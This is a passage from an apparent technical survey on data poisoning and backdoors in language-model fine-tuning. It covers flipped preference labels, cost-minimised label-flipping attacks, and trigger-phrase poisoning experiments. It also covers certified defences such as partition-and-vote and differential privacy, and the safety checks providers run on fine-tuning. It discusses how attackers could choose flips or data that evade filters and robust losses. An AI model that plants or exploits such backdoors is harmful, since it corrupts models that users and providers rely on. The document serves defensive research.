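A backdoor would probably get around such a limit, because the stored prompts do not contain the trigger. As a rough illustration, suppose the safeguard holds the score for requests without the trigger at u = 0 in the regression used earlier for backdoors. With k = 100 planted examples and λ = 20, the trigger's score is still k/(k + λ) = 0.83, the same as with an unlimited supply of refusals.

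Bad advice could get past Antibody's weights for a similar reason. An aligned model is unlikely to refuse an ordinary question about headaches, so a subtly wrong answer keeps a high weight. Even with openly harmful examples, Antibody was weakest when the customer's data were general instructions. In that case, its harm rate was 24.2% in a single run of 100 passes, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training and 11.4% for Lisa.

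In all the fine-tuning comparisons above, the researchers mixed harmful examples from BeaverTails or sets derived from it into the customer's data, but did not select them to defeat a particular safeguard. A customer who knew the method could look for training examples that raise harm while leaving the stored safe replies as likely as before, and these results do not show how much harm such examples would do.

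### Why a flipped label keeps its influence

In preference training, a flipped label teaches the model to prefer the worse of two replies. Write h for the bracket in the DPO loss multiplied by β, so that the loss is −log σ(h). This margin h is positive when the model favours the reply that the label marks as preferred, and σ(h) is the probability the model gives to the label. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(h)), so each pair pushes its own margin up with strength

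1 − σ(h).

The gradient from a correctly labelled pair with a margin of h = 4 is scaled by 0.018. Swapping the label changes the margin to −4 and raises the scaling factor to 0.982, about 55 times as much. The factor approaches its maximum of 1 as the label becomes more implausible. If flipped pairs make up a small share ε of the data, the best-fitting weights move by roughly ε times the average gradient of those pairs, rescaled by the curvature of the loss. Each flipped pair therefore has a bounded effect on the weights, as an outlier does on the median, but the effect does not shrink toward zero in extreme cases.

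Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, proved that their alternative, Hölder-DPO, has the redescending property, in which the influence of a sufficiently extreme point falls to zero. They also examined four other variants of DPO and concluded that none has it. In their analysis, Hölder-DPO multiplies the gradient of a flipped pair by σ(h)^γ, where γ is a positive setting. For the loss they use in practice,

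−(1 + γ) σ(h)^γ + γ σ(h)^(1+γ),

the derivative gives a push of γ(1 + γ) σ(h)^γ (1 − σ(h))². The last factor has an extra power because they approximate one term of the theoretical loss with an average over the training data.

| Margin h | Push under DPO | Push under Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.066 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.066 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.002 |

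A small calculation relates this to the breakdown point. Suppose the same pair occurs many times and a fraction ε of its labels are flipped. Under DPO, the correct labels push the margin one way and the flipped ones push it back, for a net push of

(1 − ε)(1 − σ(h)) − εσ(h) = 1 − ε − σ(h).

Training settles where σ(h) = 1 − ε, so a model trained with 40% flipped labels gives the better reply a probability of 60%. It reproduces the proportions in its data, as in the earlier calculation for a model that fits its data exactly. Under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, the net push is

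6(1 − 2ε) σ(h)² (1 − σ(h))²,

which favours the majority whenever ε is below one half. The preference then reverses abruptly at 50%, as the median does.

Larger values of γ make the outcome depend on where training starts. With γ = 4 and 40% of the labels flipped, the model learns the correct preference only if it already gives the better reply a probability above 45%. DPO starts every pair at 50%, which is just enough, but training on similar flipped pairs could push that probability below 45% first.

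The theory assumes that fewer than half of the labels are flipped. The proof of the redescending property also needs the gradients of the replies' log-probabilities to be bounded and not to change too abruptly with the weights. Estimating ε from the trained model also requires assuming that a model of the true preferences gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. This assumption fails for pairs on which people disagree. If 55% of annotators prefer one reply, the opposite label has a probability of about 45%. Fujisawa and colleagues also note that their definition of robustness treats the majority's preference as correct and the minority's as noise.

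The researchers tested Hölder-DPO on a GPT-2 model that learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs of replies, with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped at random. Hölder-DPO scored higher than the four alternatives at every percentage of flipped labels, and its score fell only slightly as that percentage rose. The test suited the method because the researchers had first removed all pairs whose replies were close in quality. On larger models trained on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped, the gain was moderate. For an 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to the reference reply 63.1% of the time with Hölder-DPO and 58.0% with DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.7% and 60.2%.

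These experiments support a flatter error curve for random flips, but none of them measured a harm rate. The influence function describes the error curve only where ε is close to zero, so the redescending property does not by itself give a breakdown point.

### Estimating the share of flipped labels

Some methods need to know ε in advance. As Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, note, an earlier version of DPO designed for noisy labels takes it as given. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate it from the trained model instead. If training has ignored the flipped pairs, the model fits only the remaining fraction 1 − ε of the data, and a scale factor added to the model will come out near 1 − ε. Write p for the probability σ(h) that the trained model gives to each label. Their estimate then simplifies to

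1 − mean(p) · mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(γ+1)).

If 80% of the pairs have the same p and the other 20% have p = 0, the formula returns exactly 20%. The estimate is too low when the model has partly learned the flipped labels. For example, if 40% of the labels are flipped and the model gives the flipped labels a probability of 0.3 and the correct ones 0.9, the estimate with γ = 2 is 23%.

The film-review experiment gave a similar result. The estimates were accurate up to a true share of 20% flipped pairs and then levelled off, reaching only 23.7% when the true share was 40%. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41.2%, but the fraction of flagged pairs that were flipped fell from 93% to 83%. A provider that does not know the true share has no obvious way to choose between these settings.

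The formula's estimate can also be above zero when no labels are flipped, because it responds to any variation in p. If every label is correct but half of the pairs are easy, with p = 0.95, and half are close calls, with p = 0.55, the estimate is 12%. This matters for Fujisawa and colleagues' estimate that about 25% of the labels are wrong in Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Earlier work had found a similar level of inconsistency. But when Fujisawa and colleagues read the flagged pairs, they often found requests that a model should refuse, with two replies that both gave the information, so neither label was clearly right.

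Removing the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged improved the results of every training method tested. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data, so Hölder-DPO may be as useful for choosing which pairs people should check as for the final training.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

Randomly flipped labels are a weaker test of a training method than labels an attacker chooses to flip. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, studied the smallest number of flipped labels that can steer a model to a behaviour the attacker chooses. They assume that preferences depend on a fixed set of numerical features of each reply. The labels then affect the result of training only through one sum per feature. Many different sets of flips lead to the same sums, so an attacker can use the smallest of them.

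Kusaka and colleagues derive lower and upper bounds on the minimum. The minimum tends to be low when the dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, because the attacker then has more sets of flips to choose from. More data can therefore lower the share of flips that an attack needs, although larger datasets are usually expected to be safer. A richer set of features raises the minimum or leaves it unchanged.

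These bounds describe an idealised case in which the attacker can adjust each label's probability continuously and training finds the exact best fit. In a real model the features also change during training, so the theory gives a cautious lower limit that an attacker may be unable to reach. The attacks tested on language models aimed for longer replies, not harmful ones, so the results do not establish how many flips would break alignment.

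The experiments also used ordinary DPO, while Fujisawa and colleagues flipped labels at random, so neither tested a robust loss against flips chosen to defeat it. The table of pushes suggests that an attacker targeting Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 would flip pairs with margins near zero, because a pair has the most influence when its margin is zero. Human reviewers are also least likely to question the labels on these pairs.

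## Bounds that can be proved

Experiments can only give upper limits on a breakdown point. A certificate gives a lower limit. It is a proof that no change to at most k training examples can alter a stated output. The certificates that come closest to covering language models rely on votes among many separately trained models. Others rely on random noise in training or on calculating in advance every result that training could reach.

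### Partition and vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split a training set into S disjoint shards and train a separate model on each. The models vote on every query, and the most common answer wins. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning data into a number, assigns each example to a shard based only on that example's content, so adding or removing an example changes only one shard. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples in each shard and fix the random seed, so that retraining a model on the same data gives the same answers.

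If the winning answer leads every rival by at least 2k + 1 votes, k additions or removals cannot change the result. The k changes affect at most k shards, so at most k models can vote differently. The winner loses at most k votes and any rival gains at most k, so the lead shrinks by at most 2k and is still at least 1.

Suppose a bank splits 90 fine-tuning examples into nine shards of ten, and the nine models vote on whether to refuse a request to forge a cheque. Eight refuse and one complies. The table shows the worst possible vote after each change.

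| Changed examples | Votes to refuse | Votes to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

Each change can reduce the lead by at most two votes, so with a lead of seven, refusal still wins after any three changes, whatever the attacker writes. The proof assumes that a single bad example can take complete control of a model. This is pessimistic, because most of the models discussed earlier needed several harmful examples before they stopped refusing.

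The same argument covers backdoors. A prompt that contains a trigger is just another query, and k planted examples can change the responses of at most k models in the bank. This limit holds even if the trigger is unknown.

### How small the shards must be

Even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only S, so k has to be below S/2. If n examples fill S equal shards, each shard holds m = n/S examples, and the tolerated share is

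ε = k/n < S/(2n) = 1/(2m).

To withstand a corrupted share ε, each shard must therefore hold fewer than 1/(2ε) examples.

This assumes that each corrupted example counts as one change, which is right for an attacker who only adds examples. The limit is half as large for an attacker who replaces examples, because Levine and Feizi count each replacement as two changes, a removal and an addition. They count both because the new example may land in a different shard from the old one.

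| Corrupted share | Examples per shard, if the attacker adds | Examples per shard, if the attacker replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | under 500 | under 250 |
| 1% | under 50 | under 25 |
| 10% | under 5 | under 2.5 |

A provider can avoid the double count if the attacker can alter only part of an example and the hash ignores that part. For example, the hash for preference data could use the prompt and the two replies in alphabetical order, so that swapping the labels leaves the pair in the same shard.

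Models trained on small shards are weak. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the number of additions or removals for which the answer stayed correct on at least half of the test pictures.

| Shards | Pictures per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
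| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Going from 50 shards to 250 raised the theoretical maximum fivefold but lowered the actual certificate, because the weaker models disagreed more. With 1,000 shards, the vote was wrong on more than half of the pictures, so the median picture could not be certified. The best result was a tolerance of nine changes, or 0.018% of the data. Handwritten digits are easier to learn. With 1,200 shards of 50 digits each, the vote was 95.9% accurate, and at least half of the test digits were certified against 448 changes, or 0.75% of the data.

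One extreme case comes close to the median's tolerance of one half. To tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, Levine and Feizi first sorted 13,007 unlabelled pictures into two clusters, so that each shard needed only one labelled picture. The result was 95.5% accurate, and every correct answer stayed correct with 5,952 labels (45.8%) flipped. This worked because there was almost nothing left to learn from the labels. Fine-tuning has some of the same advantage, since a pretrained model may learn a simple task from a few dozen examples, but a harder task will need larger shards and so tolerate a smaller fraction of corrupted data.

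This ceiling may also apply to defences that don't use voting. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient method needs m clean examples to learn a task, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of n/m corrupted examples in a training set of n. They prove this for several simple tasks, including one in which each class follows a normal distribution.

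The general argument compares two data distributions that call for different answers and are a total variation distance δ apart. Telling them apart reliably takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples. An attacker can make one look exactly like the other by changing, on average, a fraction δ of the examples. If δ is 1%, learning the right answer takes at least on the order of 100 clean examples, and an attacker who corrupts about 1% of the data can make learning it impossible.

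The conjecture applies only to methods whose answers follow the training labels. This excludes a method that always gives the same answer, much as Davies and Gather's equivariance requirement excludes an estimator that ignores the data. The conjecture therefore limits what a model can safely learn from a customer's data, but not how well a provider could protect refusals the model had already learned.

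The exact ceiling of 1/(2m) depends on the assumption that one change is enough to control a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flipped labels each shard's model can withstand, then finds the smallest set of flips that would overturn the vote. On CIFAR-10, this method certified a median of 219 flips with ten shards of 5,000 images, and 173 with 1,000 shards. Counting votes alone could never certify more than five flips with ten shards.

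That is a large gain, but the calculation covers only flipped labels, and it is exact only for infinitely wide networks, whose training has a simple mathematical description. The proof also assumes that the feature extractor used to process the pictures is clean. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had better certificates than the ensemble, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether splitting the data helps when the underlying method is already robust.

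Counting examples is also the wrong measure if an attacker controls a whole source. A company might buy data from nine suppliers, one of which corrupts everything it sends. If each supplier's data forms its own shard, the proof above applies to suppliers instead of examples, and four bad suppliers cannot overturn a unanimous vote, however many examples they corrupt. If all nine are the same size, those four supply 44% of the data. The ceiling on shard size does not apply because the corruption stays in four shards.

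Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, use a related idea without a vote at answer time. They train one model per source, then score each possible next token by the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If three models give a token probabilities of 0.60, 0.02 and 0.03, its score is 0.02, whereas the average would be 0.22. They rescale the scores to sum to 1, sample new training replies from them, and train a single new model on those replies. In one experiment, this kept the model's ability to classify users' requests and reduced unsafe medical advice. The method needs the useful skill to appear in more sources than any one kind of harm does, and the evidence for it is experimental.

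### From labels to text

A classifier gives one answer from a short list, whereas a language model chooses thousands of tokens in a row. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition and vote to language models and distinguishes two guarantees. A reply is stable if no k changes to the training data can alter any of its tokens. It is valid if no k changes can make the model produce an output from a stated list of harmful ones. Stability is often stricter than necessary, because changing a reply's first word from "Sorry" to "Unfortunately" violates it without making the reply more dangerous.

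Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets 10 votes, "I" gets 7, "That" gets 2 and "Sure" gets 1. "Sorry" leads by three votes, so it is certain to win if one vote changes, but not if two do. An attacker who wants "Sure" to win has to change more votes, and the best strategy is always to take each one from whichever word is in the lead.

| Changes | Sorry | I | That | Sure |
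|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

Four changes cannot make "Sure" win, five produce a three-way tie, and six make it win outright. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates the number of changes needed directly. It lowers the vote counts of the leading words together, level by level, and gives every freed vote to the target word.

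However, their printed formula mistakenly starts from the votes the target already has, so it returns the target's final number of votes instead of the number of changes. If 12 models vote for "Sorry" and 8 for "Sure", three changes are enough to reverse the result, but the formula gives 10. Subtracting the target's original votes corrects the formula. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the reported certificates are too high, especially where the target already had many votes.

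A token's certificate holds only if the earlier tokens stay the same, because an attacker who changes the second token also changes the models' input for the vote on the fifth. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have all the models vote on each token given the same winning text so far, and they use the weakest certificate of any token as the certificate for the whole reply. If k is below that value, the first token cannot change, so the second vote follows the same text as before, and so on to the end.

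For each word of a harmful phrase, they give the models the words before it and calculate how many changes would make that word win. They again take the smallest of these numbers. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because an attacker needs every word to win and can be blocked by a single word that is out of reach.

Voting on every token is slow, because each model has to wait for all the others before it can continue. It is faster to have each model write several tokens alone and then vote on whole phrases. Longer phrases tend to split the vote, though, since "I can't help with that" and "I can't assist with that" count as different answers.

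### Certified tool calls and preference training

Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment involved an assistant that chooses which outside software tool to call. They divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and trained a LoRA adapter for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each shard. They counted every valid tool call other than the one the ensemble chose as harmful.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Median certificate | Share of the data |
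|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | none | none |
| Adapters in all layers | 67% | 249 changes | 0.5% |
| Adapters in the last three layers | 54% | 163 changes | 0.33% |

The median of 249 is almost the highest value that 500 shards allow. Under the corrected formula, this means that for half of the requests, at least 497 of the 500 models chose the same tool. A certificate protects wrong choices as strongly as right ones, and the vote was wrong on 33% of requests.

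Ghitu and Wicker interpret the result as resistance to 249 poisoned examples, which is correct if the examples are added to the data. If they replace existing examples, the guarantee covers only 124, or 0.25% of the data, because a replacement counts as two changes under the definition Ghitu and Wicker share with Levine and Feizi.

On one GPU, training all 500 adapters took less than two hours, and answering each request took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the models in parallel would cut the wait to about 0.3 seconds, but every request would still use the computation of 500 models. Restricting the adapters to the last three layers made answering up to six times faster, because the models share the earlier layers.

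The other main experiment used DPO on Anthropic's public preference dataset, which Fujisawa and colleagues had checked for wrong labels. Ghitu and Wicker split it into 20 shards, so a certificate could cover at most nine changes. For validity, they treated the unsafe reply in each pair as the harmful output. The table shows how many test prompts had a certificate for the first token.

| Model | Token cannot change, k = 1 | Token cannot change, k = 9 | Harmful token blocked, k = 1 | Harmful token blocked, k = 9 |
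|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 94.6% | 45.5% | 100% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 86.3% | 9.6% | 100% | 26.2% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 91.8% | 22.5% | 100% | 38.6% |

Adding a run-off between the leading tokens raised stability at nine changes to between 42% and 62%. Even with the run-off, the guarantees covered only the start of a reply, on average about eight tokens at one change and about one token at nine.

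Nine changes are about 0.006% of this dataset's roughly 161,000 training pairs. The formula for the ceiling gives the same percentage for shards of about 8,000 pairs. To certify against changes to 1% of the dataset, a provider would need more than 3,200 shards, each with fewer than 50 preference pairs.

Certificates that cover many prompts at once can be stronger, because an attacker has to choose one set of corrupted shards for all of them. Using this approach, Ghitu and Wicker report that 93% to 99% of harmful first tokens could not be reached by an attacker making nine changes. That figure needs checking, because their printed optimisation problem stops the attacker from using any shard that does not already vote for the harmful token, whereas their explanation excludes only shards that already do. For stability, the approach raised the share of certified first tokens by up to nine percentage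 points at five changes, but by less than one point at nine changes.

They also tested an actual attack far larger than the certificate covers. They altered 10% of the preference pairs so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen company, politician or topic. At the higher of two sampling temperatures, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model and at most 5.7% on the ensemble. Voting may not explain all of the difference. Each of the 20 models trained on a twentieth of the poisoned pairs, for 250 steps instead of 5,000, and in earlier experiments backdoors depended on the number of planted examples a model trained on.

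### Harm that the certificates do not rule out

A validity certificate rules out the outputs on a list. This works well for tool calls, because a company can list every valid call, but no list of harmful advice is complete. Blocking one recipe for a poison does not block a paraphrase of it, and a model that cannot begin with "Sure" can still comply after a different opening. The definition of ε*(τ) requires a bound on the harm rate, which would have to cover all harmful replies to every prompt in the test.

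The proof also assumes that the starting model is fixed and clean. All the shard models start from the same weights, so a backdoor in those weights would appear in all of them, even if the customer's dataset were clean. The vote would then be unanimous, and the certificate would be at its maximum.

A certificate shows that an ensemble's answer would stay the same if the training data changed slightly, but that answer may be unsafe. Ordinary examples sometimes weaken refusals, so the models trained on most shards may comply with a dangerous request. If all nine of the bank's models explain how to forge a cheque, the certificate guarantees that the ensemble would still do so after any four changes to the training data. A provider therefore also has to measure the harm rate of the whole ensemble.

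### Bounds from differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. It does so by limiting the influence of every single example, which also limits the influence of a corrupted one. A randomised training method A is differentially private with parameter ρ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible results,

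Pr[ A(D) ∈ O ] ≤ e^ρ · Pr[ A(D′) ∈ O ].

A common way to make training differentially private is to cap the length of each example's gradient and add random noise to every update. Papers usually write ε for the privacy parameter.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) extends the limit to k corrupted examples. An attacker can change the k examples one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ρ, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kρ). Replacing an example counts as one change.

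Suppose fine-tuning on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a model whose harm rate exceeds τ. The table gives the highest possible chance after k changes to the data.

| Changed examples | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% | no limit |
| 10 | 0.27% | no limit | no limit |
| 50 | 15% | no limit | no limit |

At ρ = 8, one changed example can multiply the risk by 2,981, which takes a 0.1% risk past 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. At ρ = 0.1, the bound gives a useful lower limit on the breakdown point. If the customer accepts a failure chance c of 5%, 39 changed examples are still safe, because 0.1% · e^3.9 is 4.9%. In a dataset of 5,000 examples, the breakdown point is then at least 40/5,000, or 0.8%.

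Unlike voting, this bound covers the harm rate itself and needs no list of harmful outputs. But it depends on k, so at a fixed ρ the tolerated share falls as the dataset grows. A larger dataset can offset this because each example has less influence on the average, so the same amount of noise may give a smaller ρ.

The assumed 0.1% risk on clean data is hard to confirm. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 training runs without a failure, and a customer whose data may be corrupted has no clean dataset for those runs. Strong privacy also requires a lot of noise, so a provider would have to check that the model still learns the customer's task.

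Many methods satisfy only a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The constant accumulates with each change. For a starting risk p, the limit after k changes becomes

e^(kρ) · p + δ · (e^(kρ) − 1)/(e^ρ − 1).

With ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the limit for 50 changes rises from 14.8% to 16.2%. With δ = 0.001, it would exceed 100%.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two simple private learning methods, using gradient descent to search for the most damaging changes. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough examples, but they did less damage than the bound allows, so either the bound is loose or better attacks exist.

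### Calculating every possible result of training

A more direct approach leaves the training method as it is and calculates how far an attacker could shift the model's weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each training step, it calculates the largest and smallest update that any allowed corruption could cause and widens the limits accordingly. If every model within the final limits gives the same answer to a query, no allowed corruption could have changed that answer.

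The calculation typically adds less than twice the computation of ordinary training, but the limits can widen quickly. This happens because the calculation allows for a different worst set of examples for each weight, although a real attacker has to pick one set for all of them. Each step also starts from the widened limits of the step before. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data. The bounds were especially loose for log loss with many classes, and a language model has one class for every token in its vocabulary.

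Exact certification removes this slack. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Some of its variables are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker corrupts a given example. If the solver finishes, it returns the most damaging attack and a proof that no other attack does more damage. For a fixed training recipe, this gives the exact breakdown point, which neither experiments nor the looser certificates can provide.

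So far this works only for very small problems. All the experiments used a model with a single linear layer, 80 to 320 training examples, and a one-hour time limit. On one artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver found the provably worst attack for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it ran out of time and returned a valid but looser bound. Each result also holds for only one set of initial weights and one order of the data.

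The number of yes-or-no variables in such a problem grows with the product of the network's width, its depth, the batch size and the number of training steps. A network with 32 layers of 4,096 units, trained for 100 steps in batches of 32, would need about 400 million variables, even if each example were a single token. These programs also cannot represent log loss exactly, so an exact certificate for a language model would require a different training loss or an approximation of log loss.

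## What a fine-tuning provider can promise

A fine-tuning provider can look for damage before, during and after training. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the usual checks as filtering the training data, testing the finished model and moderating its answers in use. Large providers describe such checks in their documentation but guarantee very little about the results.

### What providers do now

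OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, according to the June 2026 version of its guide. The categories include hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts, but none is specifically for insecure code or dishonesty. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and names the category, but the guide does not give the pass thresholds. OpenAI also asks customers to run their own tests, although it scheduled its tool for this to shut down on November 30, 2026, and recommended another, according to its *Deprecations* page.

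OpenAI also rejects some files before training. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, customers complained that OpenAI had called their files unsafe without explaining why. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had passed OpenAI's safety test, but that repeating the job with the same data, settings and seed produced a model that failed. A reply said that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. This is only one customer's account, but it suggests that passing may depend on the version of the test as well as on the model.

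The November 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Microsoft stops a job if the data contain violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and they learn which categories failed but not by how much. They do not pay for a training run that fails.

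Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives customers more control through Nova Forge, a service for building on its Nova models that it announced in *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). Under the service's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* guide (June 2026 version), AWS and its customers share responsibility for safety. AWS supplies safety examples, safety benchmarks and default moderation of answers, and uses a training method meant to minimise changes to the model's protections. Customers must test their whole application and decide whether the results are good enough.

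In December 2025, Google Cloud excluded the tuning of its Gemini models from its service-level agreements, the contracts that usually guarantee a cloud service's availability. Its overview of tuning lists no safety test that a tuned model must pass. The July 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation on measures the customer chooses, and gives fluency as its example. As of 2026, Thinking Machines Lab leaves most training decisions that affect safety to Tinker's customers.

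None of these companies says how many corrupted examples its service can tolerate. They could still make several kinds of promise, some much stronger than others.

### Screening the data

The weakest promise is that the provider has screened the customer's data. If a screen catches a fraction r of the corrupted examples, the number left among n examples is

n · ε · (1 − r).

For n = 100,000, ε = 1% and r = 99%, the number of corrupted examples in the file falls from 1,000 to ten. The table shows how many remain for other file sizes when ε is 1%.

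| Examples in the file | r = 90% | r = 99% | r = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

In December 2025, Google Cloud accepted up to ten million text examples for one tuning job. If 1% of the examples in a file that size were corrupted, a screen would have to catch 99.99% of the corrupted examples to leave only ten.

Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples broke the refusals of several models, but those experiments used no other data. Here the ten would be mixed with about 99,000 clean examples. Ordinary clean data gave little protection in a set of 100 examples, but that result doesn't show how much it would give in a set a thousand times larger. For backdoors, the formula fitted to the Llama experiments gives a success rate of only about 7% for ten planted examples among 100,000. The ten missed examples might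 therefore do little harm, but a 99% catch rate is not enough to show that.

The calculation also assumes that the screen catches every kind of corrupted example equally often. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 are accidental errors, which it catches 99% of the time, and 100 are planted examples that it never catches. Then 109 remain instead of 10. Running the same screen again would not help much, because it would probably miss the same examples.

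Attackers can prepare damaging data that passes filters, as *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) and *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed. An earlier policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for AI research and policy, warned that 10 to 100 examples not flagged by moderation tools could undo a model's safeguards.

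A stricter screen catches more corrupted examples but also removes more good ones. If the screen in the first example wrongly flags 1% of clean examples, it removes 990 of them along with 990 corrupted ones, so half of what it removes is good data. Li, Chen and colleagues found that filtering for quality removed many openly harmful examples but could still raise their share of the data, because it sometimes removed a larger proportion of the clean examples. For example, a filter that cuts 980 clean examples to 98 and 20 harmful ones to five removes three-quarters of the harmful examples but raises their share from 2% to almost 5%. A provider that reports only the share after filtering could therefore make an improvement look like a failure, or a failure look like an improvement.

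Screening mainly covers openly harmful examples, whether they come from careless staff or an outside attacker. Wrong answers are harder to catch, because a filter for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm isn't designed to detect errors such as a wrong tax rule.

### Safety data and limits on training

A provider can also promise to mix a stated amount of trusted safety data into every training run. AWS already offers this as an option. In its sample recipe for the first generation of Nova models, half of the mix is the customer's data and half is Amazon's. Safety data makes up 1% of Amazon's half, or 0.5% of the whole mix.

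The earlier formula for a model that fits its data exactly gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. A model trained on a customer's 100,000 examples would also train on about 1,000 safety examples. If all of those were refusals, and no other examples were, the harm rate would stay at or below 10% with up to 111 harmful replies in the customer's data. If only a quarter were refusals, the limit would be 27. In the first case, 1,000 harmful replies would give a harm rate of 50% with the safety data alone, but about 1% if a screen first removed 99% of them.

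The recipe sets safety data as a percentage, so the amount grows with the customer's file. It therefore makes some sense here to promise that a model can tolerate a certain share of openly harmful examples. Under the same formula, tolerating a 1% share at a harm limit of 10% requires nine refusals per harmful reply, or 9,000 refusals for a customer with 100,000 examples.

AWS does not require customers to use the mix. It advises customers who care only about their own task to fine-tune the finished, aligned model without mixing. It advises those who also want good general performance to mix in Amazon's data but start from an earlier version of the model. The earlier versions had no safety training, so the safety examples in the mix would have to teach the model to refuse as well as keep it refusing. A provider making a promise would need to set both the starting model and the amount of safety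 data.

A provider could also promise to cap the length of training. AWS's sample recipe for Nova 2.0 stops after 100 steps of 32 examples, or 3,200 in all. If half of those come from the customer and 1% of the customer's examples are corrupted, the model trains on about 16 corrupted examples. The recipe for the earlier Nova models instead makes two passes over the data, so if a file had 1,000 corrupted examples, the model would train on each of them twice.

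The short recipe also uses only 1,600 of the customer's examples, which may be too few to learn the task. Customers can change these settings. Google Cloud likewise lets them set the number of passes, the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier. If a customer raises the learning rate, results measured with the default settings no longer apply.

These measures help against openly harmful examples, whether they come from honest mistakes or an outside attacker. Refusals do little against a backdoor or against bad medical or financial advice. A strict limit on training can weaken all of these, but it also weakens useful learning.

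### Testing the finished model

A test of the finished model gives a stronger promise because it measures the harm rate directly, without anyone having to know ε. Suppose a provider draws 3,000 prompts at random from a large collection and the model gives no harmful answers. If the true harm rate were p, the chance of that result would be

(1 − p)^3000.

If a provider tests a model on 3,000 prompts and sees no harmful responses, it can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.1%, because a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass that test only about 5% of the time. In general, a test with no failures in N prompts gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/N on the harm rate.

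Few fine-tuned models would pass a test that allowed no harmful answers, so a practical test has to allow some. The table shows the maximum number of harmful answers a model can give to 3,000 prompts if the provider wants 95% confidence that the model's harm rate is below the limit.

| Harm limit τ | Harmful answers allowed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 130 | 4.3% |
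| 10% | 272 | 9.1% |

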